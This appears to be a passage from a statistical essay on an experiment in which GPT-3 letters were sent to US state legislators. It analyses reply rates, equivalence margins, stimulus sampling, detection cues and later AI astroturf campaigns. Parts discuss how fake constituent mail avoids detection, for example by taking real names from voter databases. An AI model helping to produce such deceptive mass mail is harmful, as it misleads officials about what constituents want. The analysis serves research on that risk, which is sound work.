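The GPT-3 letters would pass with any margin above about 2.6 points and fail with a margin of 2. Whether 3 points is negligible depends on the claim. A 3-point shortfall would hardly matter to a campaign that can generate letters for almost nothing, since it could get the same number of replies by sending about a fifth more letters. But 3 points is about a sixth of the reply rate for human letters. If aides were spotting and discarding AI letters at that rate, that would count against the claim that they couldn't tell the difference.

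Other fields have fixed conventions for equivalence. In pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the blood lies between 0.80 and 1.25, a rule that Tomek and colleagues mention. The ratio of the two response rates is 0.89, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.93, so the GPT-3 letters would meet this standard. But the standard was set for drugs, and there is no agreed standard for constituent mail.

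Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect they have adequate power to detect. This seems a poor rule for audits, because smaller studies get wider margins. With two groups of 25 and rates near 50%, the margin would be about 41 percentage points.

The 3-point margin used here was set after the GPT-3 results, so it illustrates the method but can't confirm anything. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) is about this problem.

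Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, preregistered an equivalence test of whether telling people that they were talking to an AI made a chatbot less persuasive, with a margin of 3.7 points on a 100-point attitude scale. The label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within the margin. The interval is more informative than the pass because it leaves room for a reduction of only about 2 points. A 3.7-point reduction would have been more than a quarter of the 12.6 points by which the chatbot moved unlabelled participants, and one could reasonably object to calling that negligible.

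Equivalence tests can require very large samples. At response rates like those of the GPT-3 letters, a test with a 3-point margin would require about 2,600 messages per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true gap were zero, and about 14,000 per group if the true gap were 1.9 points. A 1-point margin would require about 23,000 per group even if the true gap were zero.

### Testing one issue at a time

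Kreps and Kriner's letters covered six issues, with about 2,700 messages per group on each. For a single issue, the standard error of the gap in response rates is about 1 percentage point, so the 95% interval extends about 2 points either side. Their Brookings commentary reports "no differences in response rates" for three of the issues, but even an observed gap of zero on one issue is compatible with a true gap as large as the overall one.

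If the true gap were 1.9 points on all six issues, an experiment of this size would have only about a 47% chance of detecting it on any one issue. On average, about three of the six results would be significant and three would not, even though the true gap was the same on each. Multiplying the power of each test, as EGAP's guide does, gives about a 1% chance that all six would detect the gap.

The significant gaps would also be too large. An estimated gap on one issue has to exceed about 2 points to reach significance, so every significant estimate in the same direction as the true 1.9-point gap would overstate it. These estimates would average about 2.7 points. EGAP warns that significant results from underpowered studies tend to exaggerate effects in this way.

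To find out whether the gaps differ between issues, researchers have to compare them with each other. The article *Interaction effect* points out that a significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the second group has no effect. Kreps and Kriner describe gaps of about 4 points on three of the six issues. If we set the other three gaps to zero, a single test of whether all six are equal gives a p-value well below 0.001. The gaps therefore seem to differ by more than chance, at least if we ignore variation between individual letters.

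Comparisons between subgroups need far more data than the overall comparison. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) reanalyses a pilot audit of 96 Californian lawyers. Each lawyer got an email from an invented client whose race, gender and income varied independently, which made eight versions with 12 lawyers each. Because the design was balanced, the comparison by race could use all 96 lawyers. Of the 48 lawyers emailed by a client with a white-sounding name, 18 replied, compared with 9 of the 48 emailed by a client with a black-sounding name. The gap was 19 percentage points, with a simple 95% interval of roughly 1 to 37.

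In the published counts, the race gap is 25 points for low-income clients and 12.5 for high-income ones. The difference between those two gaps has a margin of error of about 35 points, twice that of the overall race gap. Estimating it as precisely as the overall gap would take four times as many lawyers. An authorship audit could similarly vary the author, issue and political slant together, but it would lose precision in the same way when testing whether the AI does worse on one issue than another.

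Testing many subgroups also produces false positives. If AI and human letters did equally well on all six issues, the chance of at least one significant gap would be about 26%, and with 20 independent subgroups it would be about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six issues, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.83%. A gap on one issue would then need to be about 2.7 points instead of 2 to be significant, so gaps of 4 points would still qualify.

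Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used Holm's method, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. With six tests, researchers compare the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by six, the next smallest with 5% divided by five, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Either method works only if researchers count every subgroup they looked at, including those they left out of the paper.

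### Repeated messages and shared texts

Because Kreps and Kriner sent between four and five emails to each office, some of the replies are related. One office may answer nearly everything and another nothing. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, discuss a standard approximation that multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

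$$1 + \rho_{\varepsilon}\,\rho_{W}\,m$$

Here *m* is the number of messages per office, *ρ*<sub>ε</sub> is the correlation between replies from the same office, and *ρ*<sub>W</sub> is the correlation between the versions that office received. If each office got only human letters or only AI letters, *ρ*<sub>W</sub> would be 1. In that case, with 4.5 messages per office and a hypothetical reply correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 2.35 times as large, and the interval for the 1.9-point gap would widen to about 0.7 to 3.1 points. If a program instead chose the author at random for each email, *ρ*<sub>W</sub> would be near zero and the variance would hardly change.

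Abadie and colleagues show that this approximation can mislead. They simulated 100,323 people in 100 clusters, with both correlations close to zero. The conventional clustered standard error was still 0.100, compared with 0.004 without clustering, because the treatment had a positive effect in half the clusters and a negative one in the other half. The smaller figure was correct because the simulation drew people from every cluster and assigned treatment person by person. They argue that researchers should adjust for clustering if they sampled only some of the clusters they want to describe or assigned treatment to whole clusters. By that standard, an audit that covers nearly every legislative office and randomises each email separately doesn't need the adjustment, but an audit of 300 offices meant to represent all of them does.

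Reusing letters is a more serious problem. Copies of the same letter also form a cluster because they share an author, and researchers want to draw conclusions about letters they never sent. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl argue that when a single example represents each category, the functional sample size is one.

They describe contradictory studies on whether jurors believe child witnesses less than adults. Most had used a single child and a single adult. When Wells and two other colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, which suggests the earlier results depended on which child and adult the studies had used. The phishing experiment has this weakness only in its human-written condition, because the whole group of 25 received the same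 email, while the AI wrote a separate one for each recipient.

For the GPT-3 letters, the effect could be large enough to overturn both conclusions about the 1.9-point gap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that true response rates vary between letters by the same kind of author with a standard deviation of 4 points. That figure is a guess and may be too high for letters with an average response rate of about 16%. With 50 different letters per condition, the standard error would rise from 0.41 to about 0.9 points. The 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the gap would barely be distinguishable from zero, and the 90% interval would extend beyond the 3-point margin. With 10 letters per condition, the 95% interval would run from −1.7 to 5.5 points. Passing the equivalence test would take about 115 letters per condition.

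*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends mixed models, which estimate variation between participants and between stimuli together. In an audit, the participants would be the offices and the stimuli would be the letters.

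## The GPT-3 letters sent to US state legislators

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, invited comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules and received 21.7 million. An organised campaign against net neutrality sent more than 8 million of them, and one college student who favoured net neutrality used a script to send another 7 million. Officials noticed because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Kreps and Kriner retell this episode in their Brookings commentary because a language model can write a new text for every message, which removes the repetition that exposed the campaigns.

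Their experiment tested whether such texts could pass as mail from constituents. They ran it in 2020 and published it in *New Media & Society* in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, so the press often treated it as news about ChatGPT. The New Republic titled its article *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, but GPT-3 wrote the letters, before ChatGPT existed.

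### Writing and sending the letters

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health policy and education. Undergraduates associated with the student-run Cornell Political Union drafted emails for the left-wing and right-wing positions. Blackwood (2023) reports in a Cornell news release, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, that the researchers gave GPT-3 twelve letters, one for each side of each issue. They then used it to generate 100 letters per side of each issue, or 1,200 in all. Blackwood, Kreps and Kriner all call the first step training, but with so few letters the researchers probably just put them in the prompt as examples to imitate, which was a common way to steer GPT-3.

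Those 12 letters may also have been the entire human baseline, since neither Blackwood nor the Brookings commentary mentions any others. If so, each student letter went out about 1,350 times and each AI letter about 13 times. In a chamber of 100 members, about 19 would have received the same student letter, signed with different names. Members who compared letters could have taken it for a form letter, which would have lowered the response rate for human letters and made GPT-3 look better than it was.

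The researchers created the senders' names by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau, according to Gothamist. The names were believable but belonged to nobody in the district. This method may also explain why a "single father" was called Rebecca Johnson. Kreps and Kriner count that letter among GPT-3's mistakes, but if their program inserted a name from the list into a finished letter, the program caused the mismatch.

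Before sending the letters, the researchers phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how many emails each received per week, so they could choose a pace that would not get the letters flagged as spam. They settled on one email every other day. If that was the interval between emails to the same legislator, each office heard from four or five strangers within about ten days. Such close spacing increases the risk that one letter affected the response to another.

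A Python program sent the letters. On average, each legislator got as many letters written by humans as by AI, and the political slant was random, so many legislators must have received letters they disagreed with. Erickson, a radio host who criticised the experiment, puts the number of legislators at 7,132.

### Replies overall and by issue

Legislators replied to 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. If the emails were split evenly, that is roughly 2,800 replies to the students' letters and 2,500 to GPT-3's.

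The overall gap came from three of the six issues. Legislators answered the AI letters about 4 percentage points less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. On education, legislators answered the AI letters somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant. If each issue had the same number of emails, the overall gap and these figures imply that the AI letters were about half a point ahead on education.

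Kreps and Kriner conclude that on the first three issues GPT-3 wrote letters that were "almost indistinguishable in the eyes of state legislative offices" from human ones. They don't explain in the commentary why it did worse on the other three. Letters about abortion or the police may rely more on personal experience, which GPT-3 may have faked badly. But if there were only 12 student letters, each issue would have had just two, and the gaps could reflect which student letters were used. Two unusually good letters on taxes, for example, would produce a gap on that issue whatever GPT-3 wrote. If student letters on the same topic varied by 4 points in how often they drew a reply, as in the earlier example, the average of two would typically be off by nearly 3 points, so a 4-point gap on one issue would not be surprising.

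The gun-control letters are also evidence that GPT-3's visible mistakes didn't lose it many replies. Kreps and Kriner say GPT-3 had particular trouble keeping to a right-wing position on guns, and the letter from Rebecca the single father was about guns too. Yet guns was one of the issues on which AI and human letters got replies at practically the same rate. Either such mistakes were rare among the 200 AI letters on guns, or legislators overlooked them.

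Some replies were warm. One AI letter came from "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had become pregnant and had an abortion. A legislator wrote back, greeted her personally and thanked her for supporting wider access to reproductive health care. The legislator who asked Rebecca about her name also agreed with her about the Second Amendment and proposed meeting in person. The proposal could have been friendliness or a way of checking whether she existed.

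### What legislators thought gave the letters away

After the experiment the researchers told legislators about it. The New Republic says that all of them received an explanation of the study and the reason for the deception, while Gothamist says the researchers contacted some. Several wrote back to describe what had made them suspicious:

- Some ignored emails whose senders did not say they lived in the district.
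- Some represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough.
- Others noticed language that did not fit. One legislator from a less affluent district said that his constituents "write like they talk", so he took the more formal letters for spam or for mail from outside the district.

Kreps told Blackwood it was "heartening" that so many legislators knew their constituents' voices. But most of the signs they mentioned suggest an outsider rather than a machine. The students' letters also carried invented names, and a Cornell undergraduate arguing about tax policy probably doesn't write the way people talk in a poor rural district either. Discarding every letter from an unfamiliar name lowers the response rates for both human and AI letters and does little to change the gap between them. Only the legislators who noticed a contradiction such as Rebecca's were reacting to something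 distinctive about the AI letters, and even that contradiction may have come from how the program assigned names.

The legislators who wrote back are also a small, self-selected group, and nobody asked the thousands of others what they had thought. Those who replied did so after learning that some of their mail had been fake, and people in that position easily remember being more suspicious than they were.

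The former New York congressman who wrote the New Republic article apparently mixed up two of the letters, even though he knew about the experiment. He prints the same two gun-control openings as Kreps and Kriner but swaps the labels, so the student's letter appears as GPT-3's. Kreps and Kriner's labels are presumably correct.

### Why so few letters got a reply

Both response rates are very low compared with those in other audits. Even the student letters had a lower response rate than any of the 41 experiments in Costa's meta-analysis, where the lowest was 19%.

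A British audit is a closer comparison because its letters were also about policy. For *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate*, Bischof and colleagues (2026) recruited real constituents to write to their MPs about their actual views on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and student finance. PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that in fieldwork from 2018 and 2019, 63% of MPs sent a holding response and 46% a substantive one. The columnist had expected higher rates, and suggests that some MPs may have thought the short emails came from a campaign group.

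Several differences could explain why the American letters did so much worse, and the experiment can't separate them.

- The senders were not real constituents, and some legislators ignored anyone they couldn't place.
- Each office got several letters in place of one.
- The letters' slant was random. The British audit found no sign that MPs favour people who agree with them, but PoliticsHome notes that American studies have found that legislators do.
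- State legislators often have few staff or none, and 2020 brought both a pandemic and an election.
- Spam filters may have stopped many of the emails, despite the precautions.

Bounced emails alone would explain very little. If 5% had bounced, as in Butler and Broockman's audit, excluding them would raise the response rate for human-written letters only from 17.3% to 18.2%.

The low rates also suggest that the 1.9-point gap understates how much readers preferred the human letters. If half the letters had gone unread for reasons unrelated to authorship, the gap among those that were read would have been 3.8 points.

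### From single replies to false public opinion

Kreps and Kriner worry mainly about representation. Writing to a politician takes effort, so a pile of letters about a bill has long been a sign that people care about it. If a program can produce such a pile at almost no cost, politicians may misjudge what their constituents want and which issues matter to them. The researchers advise legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings. They also hoped for help from software that detects AI text and from watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output. But Kreps told Blackwood that the move from letters to email may have been a bigger change than the move from email templates to GPT-3.

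The argument is plausible, but the experiment tests only its first step. The average office received two or three AI letters, on issues and sides chosen at random, and as many letters by students, so no office saw anything like a wave of opinion about one bill. Two hundred letters in two weeks might change a legislator's mind about what the district wants, or the volume itself might make an aide suspicious.

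Letters can also influence an office without getting a reply. The former congressman in The New Republic recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. An aide can add a letter to such a tally without answering it, and an experiment that counts replies would record that letter as a failure.

The remaining limits are specific to this study. Undergraduates wrote the human baseline letters, and an early model wrote the AI letters. The flawed letters that reached legislators suggest that nobody screened the model's output closely. Kreps and Kriner point out that such screening would take the human labour that a malicious campaign wants to avoid, though a campaign that cared about a particular bill could surely spare a few hours for it.

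The experiment also used only email. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that campaigns for open government, told Gothamist that legislators spend more time reaching people on social media, and that she worried more about AI there. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany noted that the experiment used invented names. A real campaign could take names from a voter database and so remove one of the clues that legislators relied on most. Blackwood reports that the researchers think members of Congress would find local clues harder to use because their constituencies are much larger.

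### What has changed by 2026

Nobody seems to have published a later audit that sends officials letters written by a newer model. Schiff and colleagues cite the experiment as their starting point, but they study how AI affects people's political attitudes and communication, including the effect of knowing that others may be using it. The response rates therefore describe one model in 2020, and readers have to judge how much of the result still holds from what has changed since.

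Kreps and Kriner expected contradictions like Rebecca's to become less common as developers trained models on human feedback, and current models rarely make them. Other signs of AI writing have replaced them. McCabe, an elected representative who has written about AI-generated constituent mail, lists evenly balanced paragraphs, long numbered demands, and citations of statutes that don't support the letter's conclusion. McCabe also mentions language that doesn't fit the named author's background, a clue that legislators also reported after the 2020 experiment. McCabe considers such writing "recognizable on sight". That may be true of the letters McCabe noticed, but there is no way to know how many McCabe missed.

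Better writing does not necessarily bring more replies. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* reports that petitions written before the platform added its AI tool averaged 2.46 on raters' persuasiveness scores and those written afterwards averaged 3.12, but the later petitions did not achieve more. A legislator's decision to answer may similarly depend more on who seems to be writing than on how well the letter reads. If so, a model much stronger than GPT-3 could close a gap of 2 points but would not raise a 15% response rate much.

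Real campaigns now do something close to what Kaehny described. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency considered a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. Government Technology, reprinting a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing it came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five, according to Canary Media. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, several said they had never written or authorised the messages, as Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) recounts. (The Sierra Club is an environmental group with a stake in the outcome.)

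This case doesn't show that AI text changed the vote. Seven members might have opposed the proposal anyway, and the same comments written by hand might have had the same effect. It is also unclear how many of the 20,000 comments were sent without their supposed author's consent. The staff discovered the false authorship by asking the people named on the messages, a check that works equally well whether the writer is GPT-3, a current model or a hired person.

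In 2020, few constituents had access to a model like GPT-3, so a machine-written letter very likely did not come from a real constituent. Many constituents now write with a chatbot's help, and an office that discarded all AI-sounding mail would discard their letters too. This weakens the case for the detection software and watermarks that Kreps and Kriner hoped for, which would show whether someone used AI to write a letter, but not whether that person lives in the district.

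### Offices that use AI to read and answer mail

Legislative offices that receive constituent mail now use AI too. Both chambers of Congress let members and staff use chatbots for official work, and staff use them to sort constituent mail, among many other tasks, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half were in use by the summer of 2026. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record through a commercial AI detector, which labelled 25% of documents from a recent three-month period as AI-generated. That figure covers speeches and other published material, so it is weak evidence about mail, but it does suggest that AI use in Congress is widespread.

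Kreps also co-authored a study with Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) that asked 120 people to play legislative staff and answer constituents' emails with suggestions from GPT-3. Some got suggestions for single sentences and others for whole messages. In a presentation that year, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, Kreps (2023) proposed that legislative offices use language models to filter out inauthentic mail.

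House rules limit how much a chatbot could help staff identify letters from outsiders. Staff may ask it to draft a reply to a constituent but may not tell it who the constituent is. An aide who follows the rule has to remove the name and address first, so the chatbot lacks the details that would best help to identify an outsider. It is unclear how many aides follow the rule. Most of those the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and AEI (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that little training came with the approved tools.

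So far, legislative offices have not let AI reply to letters without a person involved. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that Senate offices can use chatbots but not more advanced tools. The newsletter Keeping Pace says that no parliament has formally approved the internal use of AI agents, programs that can carry out a whole task such as managing an inbox. It adds that lobbyists and advocacy groups already use them to contact Congress. Some legislators object even to chatbots. The British MP Ben Obese-Jecty told the political journalist Crowther that using ChatGPT for constituency correspondence was unacceptable.

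State legislatures, where Kreps and Kriner sent their letters, often have no rules on AI. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including constituent email. Such an office can reply with much less effort than it could in 2020. Kreps and Kriner used replies as a measure of credibility, which depends on a reply taking time. If an office can draft one in seconds, it may answer letters that it doubts or has barely read. An audit in 2026 could therefore find higher response rates for both kinds of letter and no gap between them, even if aides had become better at recognising AI writing.

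## What a reply shows about deception and persuasion

State legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. In their Brookings commentary, Kreps and Kriner infer that legislators found the AI text "almost as credible" as the human text and "routinely failed to distinguish" the two. This inference depends on construct validity, which here means whether the response rate measures what they claim it does. It measures deception only to the extent that offices answer letters they believe are genuine and ignore those they doubt. Kreps and Kriner assumed that legislators would ignore obviously robotic letters, but their experiment included no such letters to test this.

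### Why an office answers a letter

Offices often reply out of routine. A former head of the Congressional Management Foundation recalls in Roll Call (2025) that House interns in the early 1980s each had a binder of the member's positions. They read a letter, found its topic in the binder and typed out the matching answer. Someone working this way needs to know what a letter is about but has no reason to ask who wrote it.

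Legislators' offices also reply out of courtesy. In LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, staff describe their replies as thank-you letters that explain the member's positions and keep constituents happy by acknowledging their effort. Davey (2026), who spent 18 months in a British MP's office, writes in *The Slop Gap* that not replying is not an option for most MPs, because constituents regard unresponsiveness as one of the worst failings. One staff member Davey cites estimates that half of the emails to their office contain AI-written text, but the office still answers its mail.

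Davey's office also sent an automatic reply to every email. Automatic replies go to all senders alike, so counting them makes any two kinds of letter look more similar. If 3 points of each response rate in the GPT-3 experiment had been automatic, people would have answered 14.3% of the human letters and 12.4% of the AI ones. The gap would still be 1.9 points, but it would be a larger share of the replies people chose to send.

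British MPs' offices in 2026 are a poor guide to American state legislatures in 2020, where more than four-fifths of the letters got no reply, so offices plainly did not feel obliged to answer everything. But a low average reply rate can still come from routine. If 16% of offices answered all their mail and the rest answered none, the response gap would be zero whatever the letters said. The actual gap was not zero, so some offices were probably reacting to the letters themselves, though we can't tell how many.

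An aide who never thinks about who wrote the letter still wrongly assumes that a constituent sent it, so the letter deceives the aide in a weak sense. But almost any coherent text would have done the same, and the reply is evidence of how the office handles mail rather than how human GPT-3 sounds.

### How much screening fits the gap

Little can be inferred about detection from the response rates, as a simple model shows. The model uses the relative gap, which is the response gap divided by the response rate for human letters. In the GPT-3 experiment, the relative gap is 1.9 percentage points divided by 17.3%, or 11%.

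The relative gap is more informative here because any two groups look alike when most letters to both get no reply. In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) stresses that employers in 197 paired hiring tests in Chicago treated the black and white testers the same way 86% of the time. In most of those cases, neither tester got the job. In the 28 tests where only one did, it was the white tester 19 times and the black tester 9 times. Similarly, a difference of 1.9 points sounds tiny partly because most letters of both kinds went unanswered.

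Suppose that a share *s* of offices screens its mail for authenticity, and that these offices reject AI letters more often than human ones by *d*. Suppose also that they seldom reject human letters and are otherwise as responsive as other offices. If *r* is the response rate for human letters, the rate for AI letters is *r*(1 − *sd*), and

$$\text{relative gap} \approx s \times d$$

Any pair of values whose product is 0.11 fits the result:

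| Share of offices that screen | Extra AI letters they reject |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Half | 22% |
| A fifth | 55% |
| A ninth | Nearly all |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. If every office screens, GPT-3 wrote convincingly enough to get past nearly all of them. If only a fifth screen, those offices catch more than half of the AI letters they receive. Training aides to spot AI writing might help in the first case, but getting more offices to check would be more useful in the second. Sampling error widens the range further. With a fifth of offices screening, the 95% interval for the relative gap allows *d*, the share of AI letters those offices catch, to be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

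The assumption that offices seldom reject human letters is doubtful, since some legislators told Kreps and Kriner that they ignored any sender they couldn't place. If screening offices reject a share *h* of human letters, the relative gap becomes *sd*/(1 − *sh*). If all offices screened and rejected half of the human letters because they came from strangers, rejecting only about 5.5 percentage points more of the AI letters would produce the same result.

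The model also equates recognising an AI letter with rejecting it. An aide may recognise one and still answer it, so *d* is the chance of recognition multiplied by the chance that recognition leads to rejection. If offices recognised four in five of the AI letters and ignored about one in seven of those, the gap would be 11%, but the claim that legislators can't tell the difference would be badly wrong.

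### A gap without any suspicion

In the screening model, suspicion explains the whole gap, but an old dispute about hiring audits suggests that there may have been no suspicion. In 1993 the economists Heckman and Siegelman argued that an audit can give misleading results even when the two groups of applicants are equal on average in every respect. Heckman later concluded that audits can both falsely indicate discrimination and hide real discrimination.

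The argument assumes that an employer calls back anyone whose total merit seems to exceed some threshold. Researchers make the merit shown on the résumés equal for both groups, and the employer has to guess the rest. Suppose the hidden part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them. If the résumés are weak, only applicants with unusually good hidden qualities exceed the threshold, and the more varied group has more of them. If the résumés are strong, only applicants with unusually bad hidden qualities fall short, and the more varied group has more of those too.

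In Heckman's numerical example, the variance of the hidden part is 2.25 times as large in one group as in the other, so its standard deviation is 1.5 times as large. If the résumés fall short of the bar by one standard deviation of the less varied group, employers would call back about 25% of the more varied group and 16% of the other. If the résumés exceed the bar by the same amount, the figures would be 75% and 84%. A researcher would report discrimination against the less varied group in the first case and against the more varied group in the second, although employers applied the same bar to everyone. Heckman adds that audits rarely report how strong their résumés were relative to the bar.

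The economist Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, proposed a correction in 2012. In his version of the model, the probability of a callback is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\beta x + \gamma - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal distribution, *x* is a qualification on the résumé, *β* is how much employers value it, *c* is the bar and *σ* is the spread of the hidden part. The penalty for belonging to a group is *γ*, which is zero for the majority. With résumés of only one quality, nobody can tell a penalty from a difference in spread. But if the researcher varies *x*, the qualification will make less difference to callbacks in the group with the larger spread. The ratio of its effects in the two groups reveals the ratio of the spreads, and the penalty can then be calculated.

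Neumark could apply this method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because they had sent both better and worse résumés. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black-sounding names. Under this method, the difference implies a spread 15% to 37% larger for black applicants, depending on the specification. The larger spread would have helped them, because the résumés probably fell below the bar for a callback. Without it, the callback penalty would have been 5 to 9 percentage points instead of the observed 3. These corrected figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

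Other audits' results have been less robust to the correction. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied it to the ten studies with suitable data. The housing results were robust, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Noise added by the correction probably explains some of this. Neumark's method also assumes that employers value the varied qualification equally in both groups and that the applicant characteristics employers can't see follow a normal distribution. The first assumption fails if, for example, employers discount a black applicant's degree.

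The critique applies even more directly to letters, whose quality varies in ways that an aide can see. Suppose that offices reply only to letters above some level of quality, that quality is normally distributed, and that human and AI letters are equally good on average. For 17.3% of human letters to get a reply, that level has to be 0.94 standard deviations above the average. If the quality of AI letters had a standard deviation about 8% smaller, 15.4% of them would get a reply, which would explain the entire gap even if no office suspected that AI wrote them.

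This too is an illustration, and the response rates alone can't confirm it. A narrower spread is plausible because GPT-3 wrote a hundred letters for each side of each issue from very few examples, and many may have been competent but dull. But it also made glaring mistakes, which could have made its letters more varied than the students'. If the spread of GPT-3's letters had been 20% larger than that of the students', about 21.6% of them should have received replies. Suspicion would then have had to eliminate 29% of those replies to bring the rate down to 15.4%. So suspicion could account for none of the 11% gap, or it could have eliminated far more than 11% of replies.

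The direction of the difference also depends on how often offices reply. If the typical letter meets the threshold for a reply, as when 63% of human letters get one, the same 8% reduction in spread would make the reply rate for AI letters about one percentage point higher than for human letters. Audits of a responsive and an unresponsive legislature could therefore produce opposite results about whether AI writes better letters, even with identical texts.

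An authorship audit could use Neumark's correction by randomly varying some feature that affects replies, such as whether a letter ends with a direct question. Naming a town in the district would be a bad choice because it probably reassures a doubtful reader more than a trusting one, which would violate the assumption that the feature carries the same weight in both groups. The audit would also have to be very large, since nearly 4,800 résumés were too few to distinguish a 15% to 37% difference in spread from none.

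The correction is worth making for someone studying deception, who needs to remove the part of the gap that has nothing to do with belief, but not for a lobbying campaign, which needs to know the total gap. Neumark regards the part of a hiring gap that comes from spread as an artefact, because researchers send résumés of a narrow range of quality and real applicants vary much more. But the spread of a model's letters comes from the model and the prompt, so it would affect a real campaign too.

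### Suspicion that leaves no trace

This would matter less if aides said when they suspected a letter was fake, but they have little reason to. Answering a fake letter wastes a minute and a form reply, while accusing a real voter of being a machine may offend them badly. If *p* is the aide's probability that the letter is fake, replying makes sense whenever the burden of replying is less than (1 − *p*) times the harm of snubbing a real constituent. Even an aide who is 90% sure the letter is fake should answer if a snub is more than ten times as bad as a wasted reply.

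The legislator who questioned "Rebecca Johnson", the single father, also offered her an innocent explanation. In a longer excerpt of the reply quoted by Gothamist, the legislator mentions knowing several people with names that suit either sex, such as Corey and Leslie. Another reader might have noticed the same contradiction, thought of the same explanation and answered only the point about guns, leaving researchers with no sign of any hesitation.

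An ignored letter is also hard to interpret, because it may have gone to spam, to an overworked aide, or to a reader who thought it was fake. After the experiment, legislators reported that they had been suspicious. Even if hindsight inflated these reports, they suggest that counting the replies that voiced doubts misses some suspicion.

AI wording is also weaker evidence that a sender is fake now that real constituents use chatbots to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) uses the term *agentic flooding* for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to government caused by AI agents, such as agents that lengthen people's complaint letters. An aide who recognises AI wording may therefore assume that a real constituent had help, and reply without realising that the sender doesn't exist. So a study of deception has to specify whether it means the false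 belief that a person wrote the message or the false belief that the sender exists.

### Why a reply is even weaker evidence of persuasion

A legislator can believe a letter completely without changing any opinion. Gothamist describes two warm replies, one to Rebecca and one to the teenager "Margaret", and both apparently came from legislators who already agreed with the letter, so there was little to persuade them of.

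Replying to constituents and forming policy are also separate jobs in many offices. LegBranch reports that answering constituents does little to bring their views into decisions. Those views reach the member through conversations with policy staff or through mail reports, which earlier research found ineffective for that purpose. A junior aide may therefore answer a letter even if its argument never reaches a decision-maker.

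An office that recognised that a machine wrote a message could still be persuaded by it, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was about as persuasive when labelled as AI as it was without the label.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The easiest improvement is to analyze the content of the replies. A form reply shows only that the office identified the topic, whereas a reply that discusses details of the sender's story shows that someone read it and responded as if to a real person. Researchers can count these personal replies as a share of all letters sent. If the AI letters got as many form replies as the human ones but far fewer personal replies, the overall response rate would obscure a difference among attentive readers.

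Requests for proof of residence are a more direct sign of doubt. But some offices ask everyone for an address, so the number of requests means little unless compared with the number for the students' letters. Equal numbers would suggest that offices were checking for outsiders but found the AI's letters no stranger than the students'.

Researchers could also ask aides to judge whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of letters. If aides labeled 60% of the AI letters as AI-written, that would show they could distinguish the two well if they said the same of only 10% of the human letters, but barely at all if they said it of 55%. Being asked puts aides on their guard, so a failure to tell the letters apart is more informative than a success. Aides who can't do it when asked almost certainly couldn't when reading ordinary mail, but those who can may not have been trying when the letters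 arrived.

The most useful addition would probably be a group of AI letters that disclose how they were written, perhaps in a closing line saying that the sender used an AI tool. This would test whether believed authorship affects replies. Suppose that AI letters would do as well as human ones if nobody recognised them, and that aides treat a letter they recognise as AI-written like one that says so. If disclosed letters got replies 9% of the time, recognising every AI letter would lower the reply rate by 8.3 points, so the observed drop of 1.9 points would mean that aides had recognised about 23% of the undisclosed letters. If disclosed letters got replies 15% of the time, recognising every AI letter would lower the rate by only 2.3 points, and the same observed drop would mean that aides had recognised about 83%. The same response rate for undisclosed letters could therefore mean that most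 of them deceived aides or that few did.

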